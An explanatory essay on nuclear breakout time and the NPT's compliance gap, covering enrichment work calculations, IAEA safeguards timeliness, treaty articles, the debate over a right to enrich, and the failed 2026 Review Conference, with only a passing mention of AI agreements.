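# Breakout time and the compliance gap in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and what they imply for AI agreements

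## How civil nuclear technology leads to bomb material, and what breakout time measures

Breakout time is how long a state would take to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb, counted from its decision to do so. It does not include the time needed to build the bomb. Analysts and negotiators have used the measure mostly for Iran, but Kelsey Davenport points out in the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) that every country has a breakout timeline, however long.

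Breakout time matters because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) forbids most of its members to make nuclear weapons but lets them enrich uranium and separate plutonium for peaceful purposes, and either activity, taken far enough, yields bomb material. A state can therefore obey the treaty and still come so close to a weapon that others may be unable to stop it from taking the last step. This range of permitted but dangerous activity is the compliance gap. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitor such activity through safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection meant to confirm that declared nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Proposed international agreements on artificial intelligence face a similar gap, and some of their designers have borrowed the concept of breakout time to address it.

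### Two routes to bomb material

Natural uranium is about 99.3 percent uranium-238 and 0.7 percent uranium-235, a slightly lighter form (isotope) of the same element. Only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction by itself, in which a neutron splits one nucleus, the split releases two or three more neutrons, and at least one of those splits another nucleus. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235 than natural uranium contains, around 5 percent, and some newer designs work best at close to 20 percent. Weapon designers want 90 percent or more. Raising the share is called enrichment. Physicist John Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs* (2026) explains the arithmetic for lay readers.

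The two isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a plant has to sort them by weight. Today that usually means gas centrifuges, spinning cylinders that drive the heavier molecules of a uranium gas outward and leave the gas near the middle very slightly richer in uranium-235. Operators therefore connect hundreds or thousands of centrifuges, each passing its richer gas to the next. Reactor-grade gas, at 5 percent uranium-235, can go back in as feed, and the same kind of machine can enrich it to 20, 60 or 90 percent.

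Fuelling a power reactor takes far more enrichment capacity than making a bomb, which causes much of the problem. By Holdren's figures, one large reactor uses about 20,000 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent each year, which takes some 2,900 modern Western centrifuges to produce. The same centrifuges could supply material for roughly 15 to 30 bombs a year. Even a programme too small to fuel one reactor can therefore be large enough for a weapons programme. Before the strikes of June 2025, Iran's plants had well under half the capacity needed to fuel one such reactor, at the low end of the estimates he cites. That was still enough in theory for about six bombs a year of the design that uses the most material.

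Plutonium forms inside any uranium reactor, where some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns, over hours and days, into plutonium-239. This isotope can also sustain a chain reaction. Some of it fissions in the reactor, and the rest stays in the spent fuel, mixed with highly radioactive waste. Reprocessing chemically separates out the plutonium, which can then go into new reactor fuel (the civil reason for building large reprocessing plants) or into a weapon. Holdren considers reprocessing more demanding and more dangerous than enrichment, and harder to hide.

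### How much counts as one bomb

The usual measure of "enough for one bomb" is the IAEA's significant quantity, which the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20 percent uranium-235 or above), or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium (below 20 percent).

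These are accounting figures. They include an allowance for losses in processing, and the agency warns against confusing them with critical masses. States with experience have built warheads with less, as Davenport notes, while a beginner would probably need the full amount or more. (Her brief gives four kilograms for plutonium. The IAEA's figure is eight.)

Published figures for uranium are 25, 27 and 28 kg, and they differ mostly because some count only the uranium-235 while others count all the uranium. The IAEA's 25 kg is uranium-235 alone. At 90 percent enrichment, that amount is contained in 25 ÷ 0.9 = 27.8 kg of uranium, which rounds to 28. At 93 percent, the total is 26.9 kg, which is presumably the source of the "about 27 kg" that Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, uses in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*. The Institute for Science and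 International Security, a think tank that has published breakout estimates for years, uses 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium in total. Albright and Burkhard (2020) follow that convention in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, which alone shortens their breakout times by about a tenth compared with using the IAEA's quantity.

The reported weight of an enriched uranium stock can also mislead, because it is often the weight of the gas, uranium hexafluoride. About a third of that weight is fluorine, so 300 kg of the gas holds only 202.8 kg of uranium.

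### The work of enrichment

Enrichment effort is measured in separative work units (SWU). The SWU formula is manageable, though Holdren considers it too opaque for his readers and refers them to an online calculator. The main lesson about breakout follows directly from the formula.

An enrichment plant takes in a mass of feed F and turns it into a mass of product P and a mass of waste W. Write x for the share of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears, so the masses follow from the shares:

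F = P × (x_P − x_W) ÷ (x_F − x_W), and W = F − P

The separative work is then

SWU = P × V(x_P) + W × V(x_W) − F × V(x_F)

where V is the value function

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln[x ÷ (1 − x)]

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows as the mixture gets purer in either direction, so it is a score for how well sorted a batch is. The formula adds the scores of the two output batches and subtracts the score of the input batch.

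Enriching natural uranium from 0.711 percent to 90 percent, with waste at 0.3 percent, takes 218 kg of feed per kilogram of product and leaves 217 kg of waste. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, which gives about 193 SWU per kilogram of product. One significant quantity is 27.8 kg, so it takes about 5,360 SWU. The table repeats the calculation for partly enriched stocks. Its last column divides the work by the capacity of a plant rated at 6,000 SWU a year, the size Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute used as an example in 2021.

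| Starting stock (uranium-235) | Left in the waste | Uranium needed as feed | Work for one significant quantity at 90 percent | Share of the whole job already done | Time at 6,000 SWU a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, 0.711 percent | 0.3 percent | 6,060 kg | 5,360 SWU | none | 11 months |
| 3.67 percent | 0.711 percent | 840 kg | 1,457 SWU | 73 percent | 3 months |
| 20 percent | 3.67 percent | 147 kg | 287 SWU | 95 percent | 17 days |
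| 60 percent | 20 percent | 49 kg | 62 SWU | 99 percent | 4 days |

Enriching uranium to 3.67 percent uranium-235, an ordinary level for reactor fuel, takes nearly three quarters of the work needed to make bomb-grade uranium. At 20 percent, the top of the civil range, one twentieth of the work remains.

Enriching uranium from 3.67 to 90 percent takes less work than it may appear. Enrichment removes uranium-238, and natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 percent, 26 of them remain, at 20 percent four, and at 60 percent fewer than one. Enrichment therefore removes most of the uranium-238 early, when the plant has to move huge amounts of material for each gram of uranium-235.

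Other sources give somewhat different percentages. Holdren puts the share of work done by 5 percent enrichment at 71 percent, and Davenport puts the share done by 20 percent enrichment at about 90 percent. These figures and the table's are all correct, but they assume different enrichment levels for the waste. In the table, each waste stream has the same enrichment as the stock one row up (or, for the first row, a normal commercial level), so the operator can feed it back into the process without loss. Holdren instead assumes that every feed is stripped down to 0.3 percent, and Henderson assumes 0.4 percent. Stripping a rich stock that far saves uranium but takes more work. Henderson calculates that going from about 20 percent to 90 percent takes 17.7 SWU per kilogram of product, or 490 SWU for a significant quantity, compared with 287 in the table. His example plant therefore needs a month,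 compared with 17 days in the table.

A state in a hurry with plenty of stock would accept the richer waste, so the shorter figure is probably closer to what matters in a crisis. But the two figures differ by a factor of 1.7 for the same plant and nearly the same stock, even though the physics is not in dispute. Leaving slightly more uranium-235 in the waste also gives Heinonen's round figure of 5,000 SWU from natural uranium, which is a little below the table's.

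A state also needs a large enough stock of low-enriched uranium. Albright and Burkhard calculate that producing 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium takes about 1,250 kg of gas enriched to 3.5 percent, or 900 kg at 4.5 percent. A state with less must make up the difference from natural uranium, which means doing the slow first stage of enrichment too. News reports therefore treat roughly a tonne of low-enriched gas as a threshold, although the material itself does not change at that point.

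### What the estimate assumes and leaves out

At the end of a breakout, the state has enriched uranium in the form of a gas. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* lists the remaining steps: converting the gas to powder, making the metal core, assembling the other components, and fitting the weapon to a delivery system, most likely a missile. The time these steps take is much less certain than the time enrichment takes. Holdren says respectable estimates for making the weapon range from a month to a year. Davenport reports that a leaked Israeli assessment from June 2020 put Iran six months from having the material and about two years from having a bomb.

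Adding the two times together may overstate the total, since much of the weapon work can be done while the centrifuges are still running. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) reports that when the 2015 agreement with Iran was concluded, American intelligence agencies thought Iran needed a year for the weapon work and could do it alongside a year of enrichment, for a total of about a year.

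The estimate also covers only one bomb. Davenport finds it highly improbable that a state would risk leaving the NPT for a single untested device. A state that wanted several would need more material and more time than the estimate assumes, and would run a greater risk of discovery.

The simple division in the last column of the table also assumes perfect machines. Henderson calls that unlikely even without the sabotage that Iran's programme has suffered. Albright and Burkhard advise against such "ideal" calculations because they give times that are much too short for small and less advanced plants. Their calculator corrects for breakage and inefficient arrangements of machines, using computer simulations made with centrifuge experts at the University of Virginia. They call the result a realistic minimum, or a credible worst case.

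Even so, their estimate for February 2020 ranged from 3.1 to 4.6 months. Most of that range came from uncertainty about whether Iran's uranium stock was enriched to an average of 3.5 or 4.5 percent, and the rest came from the assumption about how long the plant would take to set up. Breakout estimates are hard to compare when they are published without their assumptions.

Breakout estimates also rest on two assumptions that have less to do with engineering. The first is that the state works at its declared sites, which inspectors visit. The second is that nobody interrupts it, even though the estimates are meant to show how long others have to do so.

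A short breakout time also doesn't show what a government wants. Nuclear latency means having the technical means to make a weapon without having made one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026) treats latency as a spectrum that includes skills as well as equipment. It places a uranium mine and a research reactor near the low end, and large enrichment plants, knowledge of the relevant explosives, and suitable missiles near the high end. Many countries have some latency and show no sign of wanting a bomb. A government is hedging if it deliberately keeps a weapon within reach without building one. "Threshold state" is a looser label, with no agreed definition, for a country far along the spectrum.

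Breakout time measures one part of latency, the production of material. It works worst for plutonium, because a state that already stores 8 kg of separated plutonium has a breakout time of zero by definition, whether it is a hedger or a country with a recycling programme and a good inspection record.

### Breakout time against inspection time

A warning is useful only if it comes before a state has the bomb material. The IAEA's planning starts from conversion time, the time needed to turn a given material into finished metal parts for a weapon, on the pessimistic assumption that the state has already built and tested everything else. The agency estimates that conversion takes seven to ten days from plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, one to three weeks from pure compounds such as oxides, one to three months from spent fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium.

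The timeliness goals for detection roughly follow these times. In the 2001 edition of its glossary the IAEA aimed to detect the sudden diversion of a significant quantity within

- one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium,
- three months for the same materials inside irradiated fuel,
- one year for low-enriched and natural uranium.

Longer goals could apply in a state where the agency had concluded that there was no undeclared material or activity.

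These goals look long compared with the times in the table. The example plant needs three months to turn reactor-grade uranium into enough material for a bomb, while the goal for that material is a year. Starting from uranium enriched to 60 percent, the plant needs four days, while the goal is a month. In September 2023, the Institute for Science and International Security estimated Iran's breakout time at 12 days. Its analysts warned that the IAEA could have trouble detecting a breakout attempt promptly (The Algemeiner, *Iran Could Have Nuclear Weapon in Just 12 Days*, 2023).

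The comparison is a bit unfair to the IAEA, because the goals are for planning how often inspectors visit, and the agency now draws up a separate approach for each state, with its own frequency of checks. But once the remaining enrichment would take only days, a monthly visit can easily come after it is finished. The remedy then has to be either cameras and a near-constant inspector presence, or keeping the stock from being enriched that far.

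Heinonen suggests treating breakout time as the sum of detection time and action time, the time needed to bring the state back into compliance. If Iran made no effort to hide its activity, he thought, inspectors would notice within two weeks at worst, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to act formally. If Iran did hide it, confirmation would depend on environmental samples, which take at least two months to analyse, and a second round with Iran's explanations would take at least another month. A breakout time of three months could therefore run out before anyone had agreed on what happened. He thought disputes over whether something counts as a breach at all could last many more months.

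He also describes a slower kind of violation, "creep-out", in which a state lets its permitted stock drift a little above the limit and waits to see who objects. His example is Iran under the interim deal of November 2013. Its stock of uranium gas enriched to 3.5 percent was supposed to stay below 7.5 tons, but no IAEA report showed that it did. In such a case, breakout time shrinks without any single act to detect.

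### Secret sites and the quarrel over a single number

The most serious criticism concerns sneak-out, the production of weapons material at secret sites. In *Who Cares about an Iranian Nuclear Breakout?*, Acton (2014) argued that a government that wanted the bomb would almost certainly build a hidden, parallel programme rather than race for it under inspectors' eyes. He concluded that negotiators should, if necessary, concede on the number of centrifuges and use their bargaining power to secure transparency. The Crisis Group, an organisation that works to prevent conflicts, pointed out to members of Congress focused on centrifuge numbers that American intelligence also considered a secret programme Iran's likely route.

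Past cases give the critics some support. Heinonen recalls that the Soviet centrifuge programme ran undetected for years despite a great intelligence effort, and that Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea each produced a surprise. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) concludes that nominal breakout time is convenient shorthand but not a meaningful threshold.

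Those who still use the measure concede much of this. Thielmann (2014) called the effect of limits on Iran's timeline a necessary but insufficient consideration for negotiators. A State Department official, writing to the Congressional Research Service in 2021, defended breakout as "a useful metric" for quantifying negotiating goals and structuring the technical talks on enrichment. This modest claim seems right, because negotiators have to trade off centrifuges, stockpiles and enrichment levels against one another and need a common measure to do so. Brookings' *Iranian breakout timelines in a comprehensive deal* also says that the timelines make scenarios easy to compare, but warns that the construct can be taken too far. Analysts, including strategicsimplicity in *Coming Up Short*, were still comparing possible deals this way in 2026.

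Albright and Burkhard have a stronger reply to the objection that breakout time leaves out weapon work. Shaping metal and testing components doesn't require a large plant. A state would most likely do this work in secret, and outsiders might learn of it only when the bomb went off. Enrichment is the last stage that outsiders have a fair chance of seeing and stopping, so in their view breakout time should end there. Davenport worries that this cut-off makes the end of enrichment look like the last possible moment to act, and so could be used to justify a military strike while there is still time for diplomacy. Both can be right. A state would still need months after enrichment to build a bomb, but a government that plans to act in those months may not have the intelligence it needs.

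The reply on secret sites is weaker, because the calculation cannot show whether such a site exists. It can estimate the breakout time if one does. Albright and Burkhard ran it for an imagined hidden plant of 3,000 advanced centrifuges fed with low-enriched uranium, and got about three months.

Limits on declared stocks help somewhat against sneak-out, because a state could divert enriched gas from a known plant and finish enriching it at a small hidden one. According to the table, a hidden plant starting from natural uranium must do more than 80 times the work of one starting from diverted 60 percent material, and a bigger plant is harder to hide. A cap on declared stocks does nothing against a separate secret chain that begins at the uranium mine. Detecting such a chain depends on intelligence and on inspectors' right to visit undeclared sites.

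## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty permits and forbids

The NPT opened for signature in 1968, took effect in 1970 and now has 191 members. Five of them (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) count as nuclear-weapon states. The others agree not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspection. In return, they keep the right to use civil nuclear technology and can expect some help with it. Four of the treaty's eleven articles determine how close a non-nuclear-weapon state may lawfully come to a bomb.

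### The four articles

The central promise is in Article II, where non-nuclear-weapon states agree not to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, accept them from anyone, or seek or receive help in making them. The article bans no specific materials or machines and sets no limit on how much enriched uranium or plutonium a state may hold.

Article III requires each of these states to accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Exporters must also make sure that the nuclear material and specialised equipment they sell come under safeguards. Inspectors account for the material, but they have no power to cap the amount or the enrichment level. Goodman (2026), in *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, points to a clause that pulls the other way: safeguards must not hamper a member's economic or technological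 development. (Mark Goodman worked on nuclear policy at the US State Department for 30 years.)

The standard safeguards agreement mostly gives inspectors access to what a state has declared. To look for secret plants, inspectors need the wider information and access provided by an additional protocol, which a state is free to refuse. The model text for this protocol dates from 1997.

Article IV protects the "inalienable right" of all members to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, "without discrimination and in conformity with Articles I and II". (Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons.) Under Article IV's second paragraph, members undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Neither paragraph mentions enrichment or reprocessing.

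Article X lets a member leave the treaty if the member itself decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. It must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and the notice must describe those events.

The compliance gap lies between these articles. A state that declares its enrichment plant and lets inspectors weigh everything may stockpile uranium enriched to 3.67 percent. It may then enrich to 20 percent and to 60, because the treaty sets no ceiling. Enriching to 90 percent would cause an uproar, but the state could still say the uranium was reactor fuel, since some research and submarine reactors use uranium enriched to about that level. A state can therefore do everything that breakout time measures without breaking the treaty, and under IAEA monitoring. The breach becomes clear only when the state starts making a nuclear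 device, or when somebody shows that it intended to all along.

Article X widens the compliance gap by letting a state withdraw on three months' notice. A plant with a capacity of 6,000 SWU a year needs about that long to turn reactor-grade uranium into material for one bomb, so a state that kept to reactor-grade uranium until it gave notice would leave others some time to respond. But a state already holding uranium enriched to 60 percent would need only four days of enrichment, which it could begin whenever it chose. The standard safeguards agreement also lapses when the three months end, because it remains in force only while the state is a member of the treaty.

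Japan argued in 2026 that a notice of withdrawal cannot excuse a state that acquired nuclear capabilities illicitly while it was still a member, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026). This argument would not apply to a state that complied with the treaty until it left. North Korea claims to have left under Article X more than two decades ago. Other members do not accept its exit as legally valid, according to the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week*.

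### A worry older than the treaty

American officials described this problem in 1946. A committee under Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official at the State Department, asked a panel led by David Lilienthal how the world might control atomic energy. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer was the panel's most influential scientist. The Acheson-Lilienthal report concluded that peaceful and military uses of atomic energy require much of the same work, so a national plant built for one could serve the other. It also concluded that a treaty would not provide security if it banned bombs but left the plants in national hands and relied on inspectors to watch them.

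Henry Sokolski, who runs a Washington non-proliferation centre, and the policy researcher Sharon Squassoni have tried to revive this conclusion. In *Actually, the NPT doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel* (2025), they summarise the report as finding that enrichment and plutonium recycling were too close to bomb-making for safeguards ever to protect reliably against diversion. Inspectors could watch the material, but they could not detect a diversion early enough to prevent a bomb.

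The panel proposed an international authority that would own and run the dangerous activities, from uranium mines to enrichment plants, and leave the safer ones to national governments. This had a legal advantage that the NPT gave up. If no nation may run an enrichment plant, a national plant is itself a violation, and nobody has to determine its purpose. The panel also asked that any scheme give clear danger signals early enough for other nations to act, and breakout time is an attempt to measure how early those signals would come.

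The United States took a revised version to the United Nations later in 1946. The Soviet Union, which was still building its own bomb when the Americans already had some, rejected it. By the mid-1950s American policy had nearly reversed, and now favoured sharing civil technology under inspection. Sokolski and Squassoni say the United States was counting on dominating the market for enriched uranium and keeping secret how to make the fuel. But the technology began to spread in the 1950s, and by the 1970s the United States had lost its monopoly on supply.

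Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago, wrote about this problem in a 1976 *Foreign Policy* essay, "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules". Two years earlier, India had exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. India had never joined the NPT, and Wohlstetter was more interested in the countries that had. He argued that a member could separate plutonium or make highly enriched uranium, declare it all, and come within days of a bomb without diverting any material. Inspectors would correctly report that nothing was missing. Safeguards give useful warning only if the remaining work takes long enough, and the rules had no provision to ensure that it would.

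He also argued that governments could tighten the rules at little cost, because separated plutonium made no economic sense as reactor fuel. This has mostly held up because uranium has stayed cheap. His argument is harder to apply to enrichment, since most power reactors need enriched uranium. The economic case against enrichment applies only to small national plants, which usually cost more than buying fuel abroad.

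### What the negotiators said and left unsaid

The governments that negotiated the treaty in the 1960s knew that enrichment and reprocessing could lead to a bomb. Sokolski and Squassoni report that diplomats from Britain, Sweden and a few developing countries argued against allowing states to make nuclear fuel at all, since that was what the treaty should prevent. They were told that negotiators would address the issue later, but the negotiators never did.

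Several other delegations wanted the opposite, and tried to amend the draft to give members an express right to fuel-cycle technology and suppliers a duty to provide fuel. Goodman writes that those attempts also failed. In his reading of the record, the treaty was deliberately vague about access to technology. The United States made clear that "the fullest possible exchange" would not override its export controls or require anyone to sell anything.

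The American position on whether a state could enrich uranium for itself was much less vague. US negotiators told other governments that the treaty would not prohibit enriching uranium or stockpiling the product, provided both were under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the US Senate the same in 1968. Goodman considers these statements authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union co-chaired the negotiations and jointly drafted the text and decided how to answer proposed amendments.

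Governments' later actions fit that account. In 1970, the year the treaty took effect, Britain signed an agreement with West Germany and the Netherlands to enrich uranium together by centrifuge. Both partners were joining the NPT as non-nuclear-weapon states. Japan, Brazil and Argentina have also enriched uranium as members, and other governments have not treated their plants as breaches of Article II.

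### "Manufacture" and the test of purpose

The treaty doesn't define "manufacture", so interpreters had to work out what it covers from the negotiating history. The usual guide is a test that William Foster, head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, gave the Senate in 1968. Foster said that facts showing an activity's purpose was to acquire a nuclear explosive would "tend to show non-compliance". James Acton published a fuller version of the testimony in Arms Control Wonk's *What Does Article IV Mean?* (2008), taken from a history of the treaty by the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker.

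Foster said a state would breach Article II by building an experimental prototype or making components useful only in a nuclear explosive, so a state can break the treaty without finishing a bomb. He said the treaty permits enriching uranium and stockpiling fissionable material for a peaceful programme, as well as plutonium-fuelled reactors and breeder reactors, provided all of it is under safeguards. Among the permitted activities he also included research on the properties of metallic plutonium, which can be made into finished weapon parts within days.

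He added that safeguards would help reduce suspicion but would not settle whether an activity was lawful. An inspected plant could still violate Article II if its purpose was to help make a bomb.

The same centrifuge hall can thus be legal or illegal depending on what its owner intends, which Acton thinks is impossible to determine in practice. The machines look the same either way. Documents that reveal a plan are usually secret, and if a foreign intelligence service presents them, the accused state can call them forgeries. The IAEA's board can find that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, but the treaty gives no body the job of ruling on Article II. In Iran's case, the board found a safeguards breach, while the United States concluded that Iran had violated Article II.

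Christopher Ford, then a senior State Department official, presented a list of warning signs to the 2005 Review Conference, one of the meetings that members hold every five years. *NPT Article IV* (Ford, 2005) names undeclared facilities, purchases through front companies and false paperwork, security beyond what a civil site needs, a pattern of wilful safeguards violations, systematic deception of inspectors, and a programme with "little coherence for peaceful purposes but great coherence for weapons purposes".

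These are sensible signs to look for, but nearly all of them detect concealment. A state that declares its plants, buys openly and admits inspectors would show only the last one, which requires a judgment about economics. A plant too small to fuel one power reactor is a poor investment, but that isn't conclusive, because many countries have made poor investments in nuclear power out of pride or a wish not to depend on foreigners.

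Hedging is even harder to judge, because the test assumes that the state has already decided what it wants, and a hedger may never decide to build a bomb. On the plain meaning of Foster's words, the purpose of its enrichment plant is probably not "the acquisition of a nuclear explosive device". Ford described a wider duty when he told the conference that states must refrain from activities designed to develop a nuclear weapons *capability*. That would cover a hedger, but it goes beyond both the words of Article II and Foster's testimony, and a hedging state has strong reason to reject it.

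### Is there a right to enrich?

Iran makes the broadest claim. In *Statement by H.E. Mr. Reza Najafi*, Najafi (2026), its ambassador in Vienna, asked the 2026 Review Conference to reaffirm "an inherent right to a full national nuclear fuel cycle". According to the United Nations transcript, another Iranian delegate later in the conference defended enrichment to 60 percent, arguing that the treaty sets no numerical limit, and rejected any conditions on peaceful use.

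The Iranian delegate was right about the ceiling but wrong to reject conditions. Article IV protects peaceful use "in conformity with Articles I and II", and he left those words out when he described the article. A few days earlier, Iran's own mission to the UN had attached a condition, saying in a statement reported by TRT World that there was no legal limit on enrichment so long as the IAEA supervised it.

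Many developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement support a broad reading of Article IV, though often their real complaint is about export controls. In 2026 Cameroon proposed that any measure limiting the right be justified under the treaty and periodically reviewed by its members. Goodman finds little empirical evidence that export controls have infringed anyone's rights. The non-aligned states have a better argument in what members have agreed since 1968. The 2010 Review Conference, the last to adopt a final document by consensus, called on members to respect each country's choices about peaceful nuclear energy and its fuel-cycle policies. That call is hard to reconcile with the view that enrichment is illegitimate in itself, though it does not oblige anyone to supply the equipment.

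Ford and other American officials have defended a narrower right that depends on compliance. Ford told the 2005 conference that Article IV does not protect a state in breach of the treaty from the consequences, including measures against its nuclear programme. Britain's delegate took a similar position in 2026, saying that the treaty confers no standalone right to enrichment or reprocessing because the right in Article IV depends on conformity with Articles I and II.

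This conditional reading follows the text closely and establishes what a state loses if it is caught violating the treaty. But it leaves open how close to a bomb a compliant state may come, and the compliance gap consists entirely of such cases. Ford acknowledged that the treaty does not settle whether a compliant member has a right to the whole fuel cycle.

Sokolski and Squassoni go further and deny that any right to make nuclear fuel exists. They point out that the treaty doesn't mention one and that attempts to add one failed. They admit that officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama conceded the right to Iran, and call this a mistake. Robert Zarate, who has worked with Sokolski, made a more ambitious version of the argument in the 2000s. He reasoned that because Article III requires safeguards aimed at preventing diversion, Article IV should not protect an enrichment plant if safeguards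 cannot give timely warning there.

The failed amendments can be used to argue for either side. Negotiators declined to write in a right to make fuel, but they also declined to ban it when Britain and Sweden raised the danger, and states may generally do what no rule forbids. Zarate's argument avoids this problem but conflicts with Foster's statement to the Senate that enrichment under safeguards was compatible with the treaty. Sokolski and Squassoni may well be right that safeguards cannot provide enough warning. That would be a strong reason to write a better rule, but it does not change what the existing rule permits.

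The record best supports the view that enrichment is a liberty, which lawyers, following the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, distinguish from a claim. A driver who is at liberty to park on a street breaks no rule by parking there, but nobody has to keep a space free. On this view, the treaty neither grants the freedom to enrich nor removes it. Article IV opens with "Nothing in this Treaty shall be interpreted as affecting" the right, wording that drafters use to preserve something that already exists. Goodman comes close to this view. He describes the right as part of states' broader sovereign right to use their natural resources, and says the treaty generally permits enrichment and reprocessing that do not serve to make weapons.

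If enrichment is a liberty, a state can enrich without breaking the treaty, and other states can refuse to sell it centrifuges without breaking the treaty. They can also offer it money or fuel to stop. The Security Council can order it to stop under the UN Charter, which predates the NPT. Bombing a declared plant may be illegal, but mainly under the Charter and the laws of war. Iran, by contrast, claims that sanctions and attacks violate its rights under the NPT itself.

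The word "inalienable" is hard to take literally, because it would mean that a state cannot sign the right away. States have signed binding promises not to enrich, and nobody seriously maintains that those promises are void. The liberty reading does not cover all of Article IV, because the second paragraph also creates a duty to cooperate, though that duty does not extend to any particular technology.

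### Attempts to narrow the gap

Because the treaty does not prohibit enrichment, governments have tried to restrict it by other means, most successfully by controlling trade. After India's test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1977. The guidelines go beyond the treaty. They cover dual-use equipment and are strictest on enrichment and reprocessing. In 2011 the group agreed that buyers of enrichment and reprocessing technology should meet certain criteria, including NPT membership and full safeguards.

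Export rules slow down a state that has to buy equipment abroad, but they have less effect on one that can build its own machines or find a smuggler. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The rules also don't remove plants that already exist.

In February 2004, soon after Khan's network was exposed, President George W. Bush proposed tightening the rules so that suppliers would sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to states that already had full-scale, working plants. Other states that gave up such plants would have reliable access to reactor fuel at a reasonable price. Ford presented the plan to the 2005 conference as a way to close a "loophole", and noted that more than 170 members had already decided they did not need these technologies. He promised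 that compliant states would face "no real or imagined discrimination".

Some governments understandably did not believe him. The proposal divided compliant states by whether they had built a plant before 2004, much as the treaty divides states by whether they had tested a bomb before 1967. Goodman writes that some suspected an attempt to deprive them of a right. Many of the 170 did not want to enrich, but they could decline to build a plant without promising never to build one, and the promise brought them little they could not already buy. Suppliers held off selling fuel-making equipment for a few years, but the permanent rule was never adopted, and the 2011 criteria took its place.

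Fuel banks were meant to improve the offer by giving countries a reserve to draw on if a supplier cut off their fuel for political reasons. The IAEA stocked one in Kazakhstan in 2019 with up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium gas, enough to run one large reactor for about three years, and Russia set up another. States do not have to renounce enrichment to be eligible for the IAEA's bank, because developing countries would not have accepted it otherwise. The bank insures against an interruption that rarely happens, which may reassure a government that worries about electricity but is of no use to one that wants to keep the ability to build a weapon.

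Multinational plants go back to the 1946 idea of taking enrichment out of purely national control. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, argued in 2003 that all production of weapons-usable material should take place in facilities under multinational control. Several governments would own each plant, watch one another and share the fuel. Urenco, which grew out of a 1970 agreement between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, shows that joint ownership can work commercially, but it did not stop Khan from getting his designs through a Dutch subcontractor on the project. The host country could also seize a shared plant. The seizure would be unmistakable, which is useful, but the host would then have the centrifuges. Countries that already enrich have mostly declined to put their own plants under such an arrangement, which made it harder to ask others to do so.

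A few states have promised not to enrich uranium. The best-known promise is in the 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which bars enrichment and reprocessing on Emirati territory. That closes the gap in law for one country, because an enrichment or reprocessing plant there would be a breach whatever its purpose, as the Acheson-Lilienthal panel wanted. But the Emirates can ask to renegotiate if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country better terms. Sokolski and Squassoni worry about Saudi Arabia and South Korea, which they expect to ask for a right to make nuclear fuel. Sokolski notes that the US energy secretary suggested in April 2025 that Washington might help the Saudis enrich uranium.

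### Submarine fuel

A state could also lawfully remove nuclear material from inspection by using it in a naval reactor. Article II's ban on explosives does not cover submarine reactors, and Article III covers only material in peaceful activities, which do not include powering a warship. The standard safeguards agreement therefore allows a state to withdraw material from safeguards for as long as a naval reactor uses it, after making an arrangement with the IAEA.

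This attracted little attention until 2021, when the United States and Britain agreed to help Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines under a pact called AUKUS. American and British submarines run on weapons-grade uranium. The pact probably does not breach the treaty, for the reasons just given, though Iran says it does and calls it a proliferation arrangement. Australia has also promised not to enrich or reprocess, and will receive sealed reactors. But a country with its own enrichment plant could cite the precedent, make highly enriched uranium for a submarine that may take decades to build, and ask to put the material beyond the inspectors' normal reach.

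### The 2026 Review Conference

Members could have clarified some of this at their review conference in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026, but they adopted nothing. AP's *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reported that it was the third in a row to fail.

Article IV in general was not the main obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* reports that most delegations welcomed the first draft's language on wider access to peaceful nuclear technology. They disagreed about the limits of that access. Canada objected to a call to eliminate "undue constraints" because it did not want the phrase to cover export controls, while China asked for excessive restrictions to be removed. Britain wanted the final document to reflect its view that there is no standalone right to enrich, while Iran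 wanted its full right reaffirmed. Goodman had predicted before the conference that members could agree only on text that repeats the treaty without elaboration. He called debates over the scope of the right "both bitter and pointless".

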